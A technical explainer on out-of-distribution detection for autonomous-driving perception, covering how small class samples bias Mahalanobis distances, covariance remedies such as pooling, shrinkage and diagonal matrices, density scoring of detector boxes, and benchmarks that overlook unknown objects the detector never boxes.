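A covariance matrix for features of dimension $D$ has $D(D+1)/2$ free entries, or 524,800 for $D = 1{,}024$. If a class has $N$ examples, their deviations from the class mean span at most $N-1$ dimensions. With two examples in a three-dimensional space, for instance, the deviations lie along a single line. The estimated variance perpendicular to that line is zero, so computing the Mahalanobis distance would require dividing by zero.

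Software can substitute a pseudoinverse, which gives the missing directions no weight. An unknown object that differs from the class mean only in those directions then gets a distance of zero.

With more examples than dimensions, the matrix is usually invertible but can still be inaccurate. Suppose the features are Gaussian and $N$ examples supply both the mean and the covariance. The expected squared distance of a genuine new member follows from a distribution that the statistician Harold Hotelling derived in 1931:

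$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \frac{D(N+1)(N-1)}{N(N-D-2)}.$$

If the mean and covariance were known exactly, the expected squared distance would be $D$. The factor $(N+1)/N$ comes from the error in the mean, and $(N-1)/(N-D-2)$ comes from inverting an estimated covariance. Errors in the covariance that cancel on average no longer cancel after inversion, so they bias the distance upward. For example, if the true variance in one direction is 1, an estimate of 0.5 doubles that direction's contribution, while an estimate of 1.5 reduces it by only a third.

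For $D = 1{,}024$, the expected squared distance is about 1,035 with 100,000 examples and about 2,100 with 2,000, so a member of the smaller class looks about twice as novel. The table shows the formula's values for the nuImages counts, where 1 means no inflation.

| Class | Training examples | Inflation, 1,024 dimensions | Inflation, 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 202,947 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
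| Truck | 29,456 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Motorcycle | 13,682 | 1.08 | 1.18 |
| Bus | 6,741 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Construction vehicle | 4,768 | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| Trailer | 3,285 | 1.45 | 2.66 |

All of these classes have enough examples for an invertible covariance matrix, but new trailers would average a squared distance of about 1,489 in 1,024 dimensions. With an exact covariance, the average would be 1,024 and the standard deviation about 45.

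The problem doesn't show up in the training vectors, because the covariance was fitted to them and their squared distances average about $D$ regardless of class size. A threshold set on those distances would reject nearly every new trailer. A theoretical threshold from the chi-square distribution fails in the same way, because that distribution assumes Gaussian features with a known covariance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (2020) uses the chi-square distribution to convert squared distances into probabilities, but it works with the classifier's raw class scores, which have few dimensions, so the bias should be small there.

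The exact figures depend on the Gaussian assumption, which real features often violate, as the varying vector lengths in Müller and Hein's networks show.

### Simulations and classifier tests

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) measured the same effect by simulation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew training and test points from one Gaussian with 2,000 dimensions. They concluded that an unknown would stand out only at a distance (not squared) above 62 with 5,000 training points, or above 50 with 20,000. These results agree well with the formula, which gives distances of about 58 and 47 for typical genuine members, compared with 45 for a known covariance. The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, widened the gap between training and test points further.

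Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated unknown points eight standard deviations from the known mean. With 5,000 training examples, they judged these points indistinguishable from known ones. With 50,000, their measure of separation, the Welch's t-test statistic, rose from 39 to 154. But this statistic also grows with the number of test points, and the test set appears to have grown tenfold too. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, the expected AUROC is about 71% with 5,000 training points, 75% with 50,000 and 76% with the exact covariance. Most of the difficulty in this simulation therefore comes from the noise of 2,000 dimensions, and only a small part from error in estimating the covariance.

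Estimation error matters much more when the sample is barely as large as the number of dimensions, as in the simulation by Szyc and colleagues. When Maciejewski and colleagues ran a similar simulation with 10,000 points per class instead of 1,000, the Mahalanobis distance performed almost as well as the local outlier factor, even in 2,000 dimensions.

They then compared the AUROCs of four distances on real image features, which had 2,048 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and 1,664 for the CIFAR-100 network.

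| Known / unknown | Euclidean | Diagonal covariance | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

The Euclidean distance came first in three of the four rows even though it ignores the covariance. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 training images, so a full covariance per class is singular, and those results must rely on a substitute for the inverse. Every class in these datasets has the same number of images, so the comparison tests small samples but not class imbalance.

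### Sharing one covariance

The usual remedy is to estimate one covariance shared by all classes, called a tied covariance, as in the basic Mahalanobis score. The standard reason, given in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), is that single classes typically have too few examples for a stable fit. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) notes that pooling assumes every class has the same spread and orientation, and links it to linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method.

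In practice the shared matrix mostly describes the common classes. Cars make up 36% of the nuImages training objects above and trailers 0.6%. Suppose 99% of the data are cars, with a variance of 1 in some direction, and 1% are a rare class with a variance of 4. The pooled variance is 1.03. A rare object two of its own standard deviations from its mean should add 4 to the squared distance, but it adds 15.5. Sampling equal numbers from each class, as the detector-training method VOS does with its feature queue, reduces the influence of cars, but all classes still share one covariance.

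Pooling the covariance across classes does not improve the estimate of a class's mean, which still depends on that class's own examples. Even with an exact covariance, estimating the mean from five examples inflates the average squared distance of new examples from that class by a fifth. In 1,024 dimensions, that is about 205, or 4.5 standard deviations of the squared distance.

Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, tested pooling on versions of CIFAR with many images of some classes and few of others. With features from an ordinary classifier adjusted for class frequency, one covariance per class gave an AUROC of 46.5% on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on the imbalanced CIFAR-100.

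| Change to the distance | Imbalanced CIFAR-10 | Imbalanced CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Pooled covariance | 45.4% | 54.8% |
| Features scaled to unit length | 77.7% | 72.0% |
| Both | 85.7% | 78.4% |

Pooling did little by itself. Rare classes had longer feature vectors than common ones, by 13% to 49% in the examples that Peng and colleagues plotted. Dividing each vector by its length removed much of that distortion, and pooling then improved the results further. Peng and colleagues' pooled version also adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

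For another network trained on the imbalanced CIFAR-100, the combination reached only 51.4%, while a score computed from the classifier's outputs reached 67.2%. The reported AUROCs cover all known images together, so they don't show how many false alarms fell on the rare classes.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\, I.$$

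The factor $\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/D$ is the average variance, so the total variance stays the same. For estimated variances of 5, 1 and 0, the average is 2, and $\alpha = 0.1$ changes them to 4.7, 1.1 and 0.2. The third variance is now positive, so the matrix is invertible. The Ledoit-Wolf method computes $\alpha$ from the data. According to *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), it chooses $\alpha$ to minimize the expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true one. This value is not necessarily the best one for detecting unknown objects.

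The best evidence for shrinkage comes from text. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) trained a language model to sort chatbot requests, using five examples per class and 768-dimensional features. The AUROC for detecting requests outside the known classes was 85.0% with a covariance estimated from the 60 training examples, and 98.9% with the same network and a covariance estimated from about 30,000 examples. The network had learned usable features from very little data, but the poor covariance estimate limited detection.

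Those 30,000 examples would not exist in practice, so Talur and colleagues ran a second experiment comparing estimators that needed only the 60. The AUROC was 85.1% for the plain covariance, 94.3% for Ledoit-Wolf and 94.4% for shrinkage with a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.1. On a version with three classes, and so only 15 examples, fixed shrinkage raised the AUROC from 71.4% to 94.9%. Shrinkage made little difference on a dataset with 150 classes and ten examples of each, where the plain covariance reached 96.1%.

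Shrinkage relies on the assumption that a variance close to the average is a reasonable guess where data are scarce. It does the most harm in low-variance directions, because raising their variance reduces their weight in the distance. If an unknown object stands out only in those directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi found with house numbers, shrinkage makes it harder to detect.

### Fewer numbers to estimate

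A diagonal covariance keeps each feature's variance and sets all correlations to zero, so only 1,024 numbers must be estimated instead of 524,800. With only 20 examples, a full covariance matrix would be singular, while Hotelling's formula, applied to the diagonal matrix one dimension at a time, gives a 17% inflation in squared distance. In the five-example tests of Talur and colleagues, a diagonal matrix scored 93.9%, almost as high as shrinkage.

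A diagonal covariance cannot detect unusual combinations of ordinary feature values. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have a squared distance of 2 under the diagonal covariance. Under the full covariance, their squared distances are 1.05 and 20. The second is much larger because the two features rarely vary in opposite directions.

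Dimension reduction keeps correlations but discards some directions. *ReMaD* (2026) builds the inverse covariance from only the directions with the highest variance, on the grounds that the rest mostly magnify noise. With 64 directions chosen from pooled data, a class of 2,000 examples has an inflation of about 3%, compared with 105% in all 1,024 dimensions. The loss matters if unknown objects stand out mainly in the discarded directions.

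### A threshold for each class

An engineer can leave the covariance as it is and allow for the differences in distance between classes by setting a separate threshold for each. The threshold has to come from objects not used in the fit, and rare classes have few to hold out. If the threshold is the largest distance among 20 held-out trailers, the expected false-alarm rate on new trailers is 4.8%, but the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 14%.

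If the score is the distance to the nearest class, the distance to each class also needs correcting before the minimum is taken. Otherwise, a trailer's inflated distance to its own class may exceed its distance to the truck class, and the truck threshold would apply. A higher threshold for trailers also lets through more unknown objects that resemble trailers.

Few studies have directly tested any of these remedies on a driving detector's rare classes. The closest is *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which fitted feature densities to two 3D detectors on nuScenes, one using cameras and one using lidar. The goal was more accurate confidence scores, and the study did not test for unknown objects. The camera detector's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct, was 7.5% after one correction for all classes and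 3.0% after a separate correction for each class. Adding the feature density to the separate corrections made almost no difference on ordinary data, but reduced the error from 5.1% to 3.6% when the detector moved from Boston to Singapore.

### Pixels and video frames are not independent

The sample size in the formulas above is the number of independent examples, and driving data contain far fewer of those than labels. One image can give a segmenter hundreds of thousands of road pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface in the same light, and the network computes their features from largely the same part of the image. If the pixel vectors are interpolated from a coarse feature map, they are weighted averages of its cell vectors and add no new directions.

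In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) fitted one Gaussian per class to a segmenter's 19 outputs. They collected up to a million pixels per class, with at most 10,000 from any one image, so a full sample had to come from at least 100 images. This limits the effect of correlation between pixels from the same image, but a standard formula from survey statistics shows how much can remain. With $m$ examples from each of $k$ images and a correlation $\rho$ between examples from the same image, the effective sample size for estimating a mean is $km/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. For 100 images, 10,000 pixels each and an assumed correlation of 0.1, a million pixels are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. That is ample for a 19-dimensional covariance, which has 190 distinct entries, but not for a 1,024-dimensional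 one.

Video has the same problem. nuScenes has labels for two frames per second, so a parked trailer in view for ten seconds produces 20 boxes of the same vehicle. Held-out data should come from different recordings, because near-copies of the training objects would make the threshold too strict.

A class with many examples can still have none in some conditions. In *DrivIng* (2026), a dataset recorded at different times of day, the dusk sequence has no animals and the night sequence has no pedestrians using wheelchairs or electric mobility aids. A density fitted to that data uses no examples of wheelchair users at night, however many it uses from the day.

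### Class priors

Beemelmanns and colleagues weight each class density by its prior $\pi_c$, the class's share of the training data. This penalizes rare classes, although they write that it prevents such a penalty. With the nuImages counts, the prior is 0.006 for trailers and 0.36 for cars. A vector typical of trailers gets nearly all its density from the trailer term, so the weighting lowers its log density by 4.1 relative to that of a typical car vector. The next step in their method offsets the penalty by rescaling the log densities separately for each class.

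How much the prior's penalty of 4.1 matters depends on the dimension. In 1,024 dimensions, the log density of features drawn from a known Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 23, so the penalty matters little. Estimation error is a much larger problem if each class has its own covariance. It lowers a trailer's expected log density by about 140, because the inflated distance lowers it by about 230 and the determinant, which small samples underestimate, raises it by about 90. With a segmenter's 19 outputs, the standard deviation is only about 3, and the prior alone can make ordinary members of a rare class look unusual.

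Equal priors remove the penalty for rarity but change what the density means. With the training shares, $p(z)$ estimates how common vectors like $z$ were in the training data, so an ambulance scores as less typical than a car just because ambulances are rare. With equal priors, $p(z)$ estimates how well $z$ fits the known classes regardless of their frequency, which better suits an alarm for unknown objects.

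## How is a density score attached to each object a camera detector finds?

Scoring an object by feature density requires one feature vector for that object, but a camera detector computes several for each box. These vectors differ in length, in the region of the image they cover, and in how much information they retain about objects outside the known classes.

### One image through a two-stage detector

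When Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector, processes the street with the sofa, its backbone computes feature maps at several resolutions. A set of layers called the feature pyramid combines these into new maps with 256 numbers in each cell. A small network then outputs up to 1,000 proposals, which are boxes that may contain an object of any class.

For each proposal, RoIAlign samples a pyramid map on a 7 × 7 grid inside the box. The box head, a few fully connected layers, turns the resulting 12,544 numbers into a 1,024-dimensional vector. One output layer converts this vector into a raw score for each known class and for background, and another converts it into corrections that shift and resize the proposal. The detector then discards low-confidence boxes and, where boxes of the same class overlap heavily, keeps only the most confident one.

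A density model can use vectors from four places on this path:

- the last backbone stage, averaged inside the box (2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50)
- the feature pyramid, averaged inside the box (256 numbers per map)
- the box head (1,024 numbers)
- the raw class scores (one number per class).

Only boxes that survive duplicate removal get a density score, so the classifier's confidence determines which vector represents the sofa. The box head computed that vector from the proposal, before the correction moved the box. Lee and colleagues therefore also pool backbone features over the proposal, while others pool them over the corrected box, which usually fits the object better.

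One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet and FCOS, skip the proposals and predict class scores and a box directly at each cell of the pyramid maps, so they produce no pooled vector for an object. An engineer can fit the density to the class scores or to features pooled inside the final box. Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, starts from a fixed number of query vectors and refines each one until it describes one object or none. Lee and colleagues pool the backbone features inside Deformable DETR's output boxes.

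They also argue that the last backbone stage is the best place to measure distance. The layers after it are used only to detect the known classes, and their training doesn't encourage preserving what distinguishes a giraffe from a horse.

### Annotated boxes or predicted boxes

An object in a detector's training data has an annotated box and usually at least one predicted box, and they rarely coincide.

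Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Identification* (2022), fit the density in their method, FOOD-ID, to features from annotated boxes. These examples are clean and correctly labeled, but on the road the method must score the looser boxes that the detector predicts.

In *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021) filter predicted boxes. Their method, GMM-Det, keeps a detection if its confidence in the correct class is at least 0.7 and its overlap with the annotated box is at least 0.6. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The exact cut-offs mattered little, as AUROC varied by about 1% for overlaps between 0.5 and 0.8 and confidences between 0.2 and 0.8. However, a strict filter drops small and half-hidden objects, which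 may then look unfamiliar on the road.

Lee and colleagues compute their statistics from every detection on the training images, using the predicted classes instead of annotations. The statistics include the detector's mistakes, but they come from the same kind of box that the method scores later.

### The predicted class or the nearest class

A density score can measure how well a box fits its predicted class or the nearest class. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the detector labels a box "car" and the box's vector is (7, 0). Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 12.25 to the car mean and 0.25 to the pedestrian mean. Scoring against the predicted class flags the box, but scoring against the nearest class treats it as a typical pedestrian.

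Both answers are valid, because the object is known but its label is doubtful. Lee et al. and Miller et al. look for unknown objects, so they score against the best-fitting class. Miller et al. also found that when the most likely class under the density differed from the detector's label, 75% to 97% of the detections were errors. Li et al. flag every box where the two classes differ.

### Background and badly placed boxes

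None of these three methods fits a density to the background class. Such a density would have to cover walls, hedges and litter bins, and a Gaussian wide enough for all of them would probably cover many unknown objects too. Without one, however, a false box on a hedge can raise an alarm because it also lies far from every known class.

A badly placed box changes the pooled vector even when the object is ordinary. Suppose grid points on a car average (0, 0) and points on the road beside it average (0, 7). If the box is too wide and two of its seven columns of points fall on the road, the pooled vector is (0, 2). Its squared distance is 16, which only about 1 in 3,000 accurately boxed cars would exceed.

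Averaging the 49 grid points discards the object's position in the box. A fully connected head keeps the spatial layout, so Lee and colleagues expect its features to be more sensitive to small shifts. In a real network, each grid point also contains information from outside the box, because deep features are computed from a wide area of the image.

Box size matters too, as the uneven false-alarm rates in the first section showed. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, known objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown objects average 2 higher in both sizes. The AUROC is 92% within each size, but it falls to 71% when half the boxes are small and all are ranked together, because a large unknown object almost always has a lower distance than a small known one.

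PLUM divides boxes into four size levels, with boundaries at side lengths of about 112, 224 and 448 pixels, and separates boxes that touch the image border from those that don't. Within each of the eight groups, it removes any remaining trend with box area, then ranks the new box against known reference boxes from the same group. The ranking limits false alarms to a chosen rate if new known boxes resemble the reference boxes. The reference boxes come from images used to train the detector, so this may not hold exactly.

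### Densities on class scores and pyramid features

GMM-Det fits its density to the raw class scores. Unlike the softmax, a density changes when all the scores drop by the same amount. The score vector is also short, so its covariance is easy to estimate.

During training, an extra loss pulls each object's scores towards a fixed centre for its class, with a value of $\alpha$ for that class and $-\alpha$ for the others. Afterwards, Miller and colleagues fit a separate mixture of several Gaussians to each class and score a box with scores $l$ by

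$$\max_i \log \sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\mathcal{N}(l;\mu_{ij},\Sigma_{ij}),$$

where $i$ runs over the classes and $j$ over the Gaussians of that class. They choose the number of Gaussians by how well the score separates correct detections from misclassified known objects, so the tuning needs no unknown objects.

In the main test, the detector trained on 15 of the 20 Pascal VOC classes, without any training images that contained one of the other five, so it could not learn the unknown classes as background. With Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det had an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 86.1% for softmax confidence and 87.9% for the best score from an ensemble of five detectors. At a threshold that let through 5% of the boxes on unknown objects, GMM-Det kept 70.2% of the correct detections and softmax confidence kept 47.2%. With 50 known and 30 unknown MS-COCO classes, GMM-Det had an AUROC of 92.4%, compared with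 87.6% for confidence. The extra computation took about 3.5 milliseconds per image.

One spherical Gaussian per class did much worse, which Miller and colleagues attribute to the variety of viewpoints and sizes within a class. Some detectors trained without the extra loss did slightly better, but they needed 11 or 14 Gaussians per class instead of 5 or 6.

FOOD-ID works on pyramid features and stores prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class. During training, a loss pulls each object's features towards the closest prototype of its class and pushes them away from those of other classes. A normalizing flow then learns the density of the features, with a separate Gaussian centre for each class. If the most likely class matches the detector's label, the method flags the box only when the likelihood is spread evenly over the classes. A feature vector far from every class but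 clearly nearest to one may therefore go unflagged, much as it would with a softmax.

Li and colleagues used the same split of Pascal VOC into 15 known and 5 unknown classes, but they also counted misclassified known objects as out-of-distribution. Their figures are therefore not comparable with GMM-Det's.

| Detector | Softmax confidence | Distance to prototype | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 83.0% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
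| RetinaNet | 90.0% | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.0% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

Without the loss that shapes the features, the prototype distance on FCOS fell to 70.5%, while the flow still reached 88.8%, so the flexible density made up for most of the loss's benefit. The practical gain was modest. When Li and colleagues set aside the 10% of FCOS detections that looked most suspicious, the share of correct boxes among the rest rose from 79.7% to 83.6% with the flow and to 82.7% with plain confidence.

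### Backbone features in detectors trained on BDD100K

Neither GMM-Det nor FOOD-ID was tested on road scenes. The usual benchmark for driving detectors uses BDD100K for training and takes unknown objects from two large photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages.

*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) uses features from the backbone, as PLUM does, but trains a small classifier instead of fitting a density. It uses four layers of a ResNet-50 where a residual connection (which carries a layer's input past the layers that follow) passes through a convolution and then batch normalization. Residual connections help keep differences between inputs visible in the features. Batch normalization rescales each feature with the training data's mean and variance, so unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually large values.

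For each predicted box, the method pools features from all four layers and joins them into one vector. Wilson and colleagues create unfamiliar examples by shifting every pixel of a training image slightly in the direction that increases the detector's error. They pool features from the altered image at the boxes predicted on the original, and the classifier learns to separate altered from unaltered objects. The detector needs no retraining.

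The table gives AUROCs on BDD100K. The first five rows use Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50. The last uses Deformable DETR and a method from *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) that is built around a large pretrained model.

| Score | Unknown from MS-COCO | Unknown from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.5% | 88.4% |
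| SAFE, Wilson and colleagues | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| PLUM, Lee and colleagues | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| SAM3-O2D2, Görnhardt and colleagues | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The Mahalanobis row comes from Wilson and colleagues. Lee and colleagues report a figure about three points higher for the MS-COCO pairing, so differences of a few points between papers mean little. With known objects as the positives, FPR95 on MS-COCO was 57.7% with the Mahalanobis distance and 32.6% with SAFE. On OpenImages, it was 60.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and 16.0% with SAFE.

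SAFE's classifier is less dependable than these figures suggest. With Pascal VOC as the known data and MS-COCO as the unknown, it scored 80.3%, while softmax confidence scored 83.5%. It also missed some obvious cases, such as aeroplanes that the BDD100K detector labelled "car" or "truck". PLUM's higher scores show that a Gaussian fitted to backbone features, with box size taken into account, can outperform a classifier trained on artificial outliers.

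### Checking the label with a larger model

SAM3-O2D2 scores each detected box using SAM 3, a large model that locates every instance of a concept named in text, so it fits no density and needs no driving data. If the detector labels a box "horse", the method prompts SAM 3 with "horse" and looks for a result that overlaps the box by at least 0.2. SAM 3's confidence in that result becomes the score. If the object is actually a giraffe, SAM 3 should return nothing at that spot.

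The result in the table is the best on BDD100K, but it partly reflects a benchmark in which known and unknown objects never appear in the same image. Görnhardt and colleagues found that their method did best with no overlap requirement, reaching 99.4% and 99.6% on a smaller sample of BDD100K and the two unknown sets. At that setting, a car anywhere in the image confirms every box labelled "car", so a method can do very well without checking the object inside the box.

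A more realistic test with a Pascal VOC detector mixed known and unknown objects in the same MS-COCO images. SAM3-O2D2 reached 94.1% with the overlap requirement and about 92% without it. RONIN, which repaints each object as its predicted class and compares the two versions, reached 81.7%. Görnhardt and colleagues did not run a density score on this test, so the best evidence for the gap is still the BDD100K table, where PLUM trails by 2.9 points with one detector and 1.0 point with another.

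They also moved the corners of each box at random by up to a quarter of its width and height. SAM3-O2D2 stayed at 97.5%, while RONIN fell from 90.7% to 88.4%. The matching rule largely explains SAM3-O2D2's stability, because even the worst shift leaves an overlap of 0.25 with the original box, above the required 0.2. The results for small objects, 90.8% for SAM3-O2D2 and 51.1% for RONIN, are more informative.

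Class names can also mislead the method. SAM 3 matched a pineapple to the label "potted plant" but did not match an armchair to the label "chair". The check took about 0.1 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, but most of the images had only one predicted class, while a street scene usually contains several. PLUM needs only a pooling step and a distance calculation on features the detector has already computed.

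The AUROCs in the BDD100K table cover only objects that received a box. *FindMeIfYouCan* measured what share of the unknown objects in a set of MS-COCO images a BDD100K-trained Faster R-CNN recovered. The share was 3.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 3.9% with the best of nine scores.

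## What happens to unknown objects that the detector treats as background?

Most of them get no box and therefore no density score, however far their feature vectors lie from every known class.

A detector can treat an unknown object as background because it learns in training to treat regions without a labelled object that way. If a training image shows an armchair on the pavement and the annotators had no furniture class, the training loss penalizes the detector for putting a box on the armchair. The detector also tends not to box objects that appear in no training image, because it has learned what an object looks like only from the known classes.

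### Where the detector drops the sofa

The first stage gives each region an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the region is to contain an object of any class, and passes the highest-scoring regions to the second stage as proposals. If the sofa's region ranks too low, the second stage never processes it.

A sofa that gets a proposal may still be classified as background. For example, the earlier box had raw scores of 5 for car, 1 for person and 0 for bicycle, and the softmax gave "car" 97.6%. Adding a background score of 6 lowers "car" to 26.7% and gives background 72.6%.

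The detector then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. According to *FindMeIfYouCan*, engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the highest mean average precision (mAP) over the known classes on known test data, so unknown objects don't affect the choice. Duplicate removal can also delete the sofa's box if the detector has labelled it "car" and it overlaps heavily with a more confident box on a real car.

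The density score has its own threshold, often set so that 95% of known objects pass. Moving this threshold changes how existing boxes are classified but cannot recover a sofa that the detector has already dropped. *FindMeIfYouCan* identifies the detector's confidence threshold as perhaps the main bottleneck and suggests lowering it so that more candidates reach the density score. But this would also let through more false boxes on hedges and walls, each of which could raise an alarm.

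### Which objects a score can reach

Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, sort objects into eight kinds according to whether they belong to a known (foreground) class or to the background, whether the training data represents them, and whether the detector detects them as a known class. Most of the examples in the table are theirs.

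| Kind of object | Boxed, so it can get a score | Not boxed, so it gets no score |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, represented in training | an ordinary car | an ordinary car that the detector misses |
| Known class, not represented | a cyclist with a dog on his back | a person in a costume |
| Background, represented in training | a common traffic cone, boxed as a pedestrian | a common bush |
| Background, not represented | an uncommon bike rack, boxed as a person | a sofa in the lane |

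For classifiers, an unknown object is one outside all the training classes. Under that definition, nothing would be unknown to a detector, because the known classes and the background class together cover every possible object. Huang and colleagues therefore count an object as out-of-distribution if it lies outside the training distribution of the known classes, which makes even a common bush out-of-distribution.

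They test scores only on the boxed objects in the lower three rows. In their lidar experiments, they insert unfamiliar objects into recorded scenes and keep only those that the detector boxes with a confidence above 0.3, so overlooked objects cannot affect the results. They leave missed objects of known classes to research on false negatives. They argue that undetected background objects do not affect the detector's performance or any later step in the driving software.

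That argument holds for a bush on the verge but not for the sofa in the lane. If the planning software relies on the detector's boxes, it will treat the lane as empty, and some other part of the system, such as a pixel score, will have to detect the sofa.

Even among boxed objects, the right response to a low density varies. The bike rack and the cyclist with the dog may both look unfamiliar, but only the cyclist's box is correct, so software that deleted every low-density box would delete the cyclist too.

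### What the usual benchmark leaves out

In the usual benchmark, the unknown images come from MS-COCO and OpenImages and are assumed to contain no known classes, so every box in them counts as an error, wherever it lies.

Images in which the detector finds no boxes don't count toward the AUROC. *FindMeIfYouCan* found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K returned no boxes for 45.3% of the MS-COCO images and 59.2% of the OpenImages ones, so the published AUROCs for OpenImages describe only about two-fifths of its images. If a detector boxed only 5 of 100 unknown objects, a score that ranked those 5 above every known object would have an AUROC of 100%, even though the detector missed the other 95.

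The boxes that count toward the AUROC may not lie on the unknown objects. In one example, the detector misses the camels in a photograph and wrongly reports a car. A score that flags the "car" raises the AUROC, even though the detector still hasn't found the camels.

The assumption about known classes was also false. The unknown images included 106 with people or parts of people and 142 with dining tables, a Pascal VOC class. In many of the table images, the annotators labelled only the food or the cutlery. When a detector correctly finds a person in one of the unknown images, the benchmark counts the box as an error, and a score that treats the person as familiar loses accuracy. The effect on BDD100K is smaller, since removing the images with people only reduced the MS-COCO set from 1,880 images to 1,873 and the OpenImages set from 1,761 to 1,695.

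### Counting the overlooked objects

*FindMeIfYouCan* removes the overlapping images and compares the boxes with the annotated positions of the unknown objects. A box matches an object if their overlap (IoU) is at least 0.5. Of $N$ annotated unknown objects, suppose the score correctly flags $T$ as unknown and the detector's known-class label stands for another $M$. Let $F$ be the number of flagged boxes that match no annotated unknown object. Then

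$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{T}{N}, \qquad \text{normalized open-set error} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{unknown precision} = \frac{T}{T+F}.$$

The remaining unknown objects, a share of $1 - (T+M)/N$, have no matching box. The table gives results for the Mahalanobis distance with BDD100K as the known data. VOS is a training method that uses artificial outliers, and RT-DETR is a transformer detector.

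| Detector | Unknown objects from | AUROC | Flagged as unknown | Labelled as a known class | No matching box | Unknown precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MS-COCO | 89.5% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 94.9% | 21.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | OpenImages | 89.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 11.8% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | MS-COCO | 91.1% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 93.4% | 22.1% |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS | OpenImages | 90.6% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 17.8% |
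| RT-DETR | MS-COCO | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 74.8% | 33.0% |
| RT-DETR | OpenImages | 99.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 12.4% |

The detector misses about 95% of the unknown objects despite an AUROC near 90%. Its boxes cover only about 5% of the MS-COCO objects, so even a perfect density score would give an unknown recall of about 5%.

RT-DETR appears much better, but its pretraining explains at least part of the gap. The detector was trained on MS-COCO before it was fine-tuned on BDD100K for the benchmark, so it had already learned to find the classes that the test treats as unknown.

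The precision column shows that most flagged boxes did not match an annotated unknown object. Some of them may lie on real objects that the annotators left unlabelled, so the figures may overstate the number of false boxes. But these images contain no known objects, so the figures leave out false alarms on known objects. In real traffic, a score that wrongly flags 5% of known objects would add about one false alarm for every 20 in view.

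The test images are also ordinary photographs, where missing a vase or spoon poses no danger. A BDD100K detector might find more or fewer of the objects that fall onto roads. The 95% figure is good evidence that AUROC can hide missed objects, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often a car would miss a sofa on the road.

An unknown object that resembles a known class is easier to detect but harder to recognize as unknown. A Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC drew boxes around about 45% of the MS-COCO objects in images chosen for their resemblance to known classes, as zebras resemble horses, and about 21% of the objects in the other images. The Mahalanobis distance flagged only 0.2% of the objects in the first group as unknown, so nearly all of the boxed ones kept a known label. GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, flagged 26.1% of the same objects.

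AUROC is still somewhat informative. Across the benchmark's detectors, scores and datasets, AUROC and FPR95 did not correlate with unknown precision, but they correlated moderately with the other new metrics, with absolute correlations between 0.56 and 0.70.

### Checking boxes and finding objects

Xuefeng Du, who led the work on VOS, discusses overlooked objects in his thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*. He writes that VOS is meant to keep a detector from confidently labelling an unknown object as a known one, and that finding every unknown object is a different task. Because the number of unknown objects a detector overlooks depends heavily on its thresholds for confidence and duplicate removal, he prefers to compare detectors at the same thresholds. Compared this way, a BDD100K detector trained with VOS drew 25% more boxes on unknown data than an ordinary Faster R-CNN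 and rejected 63% more unknown samples.

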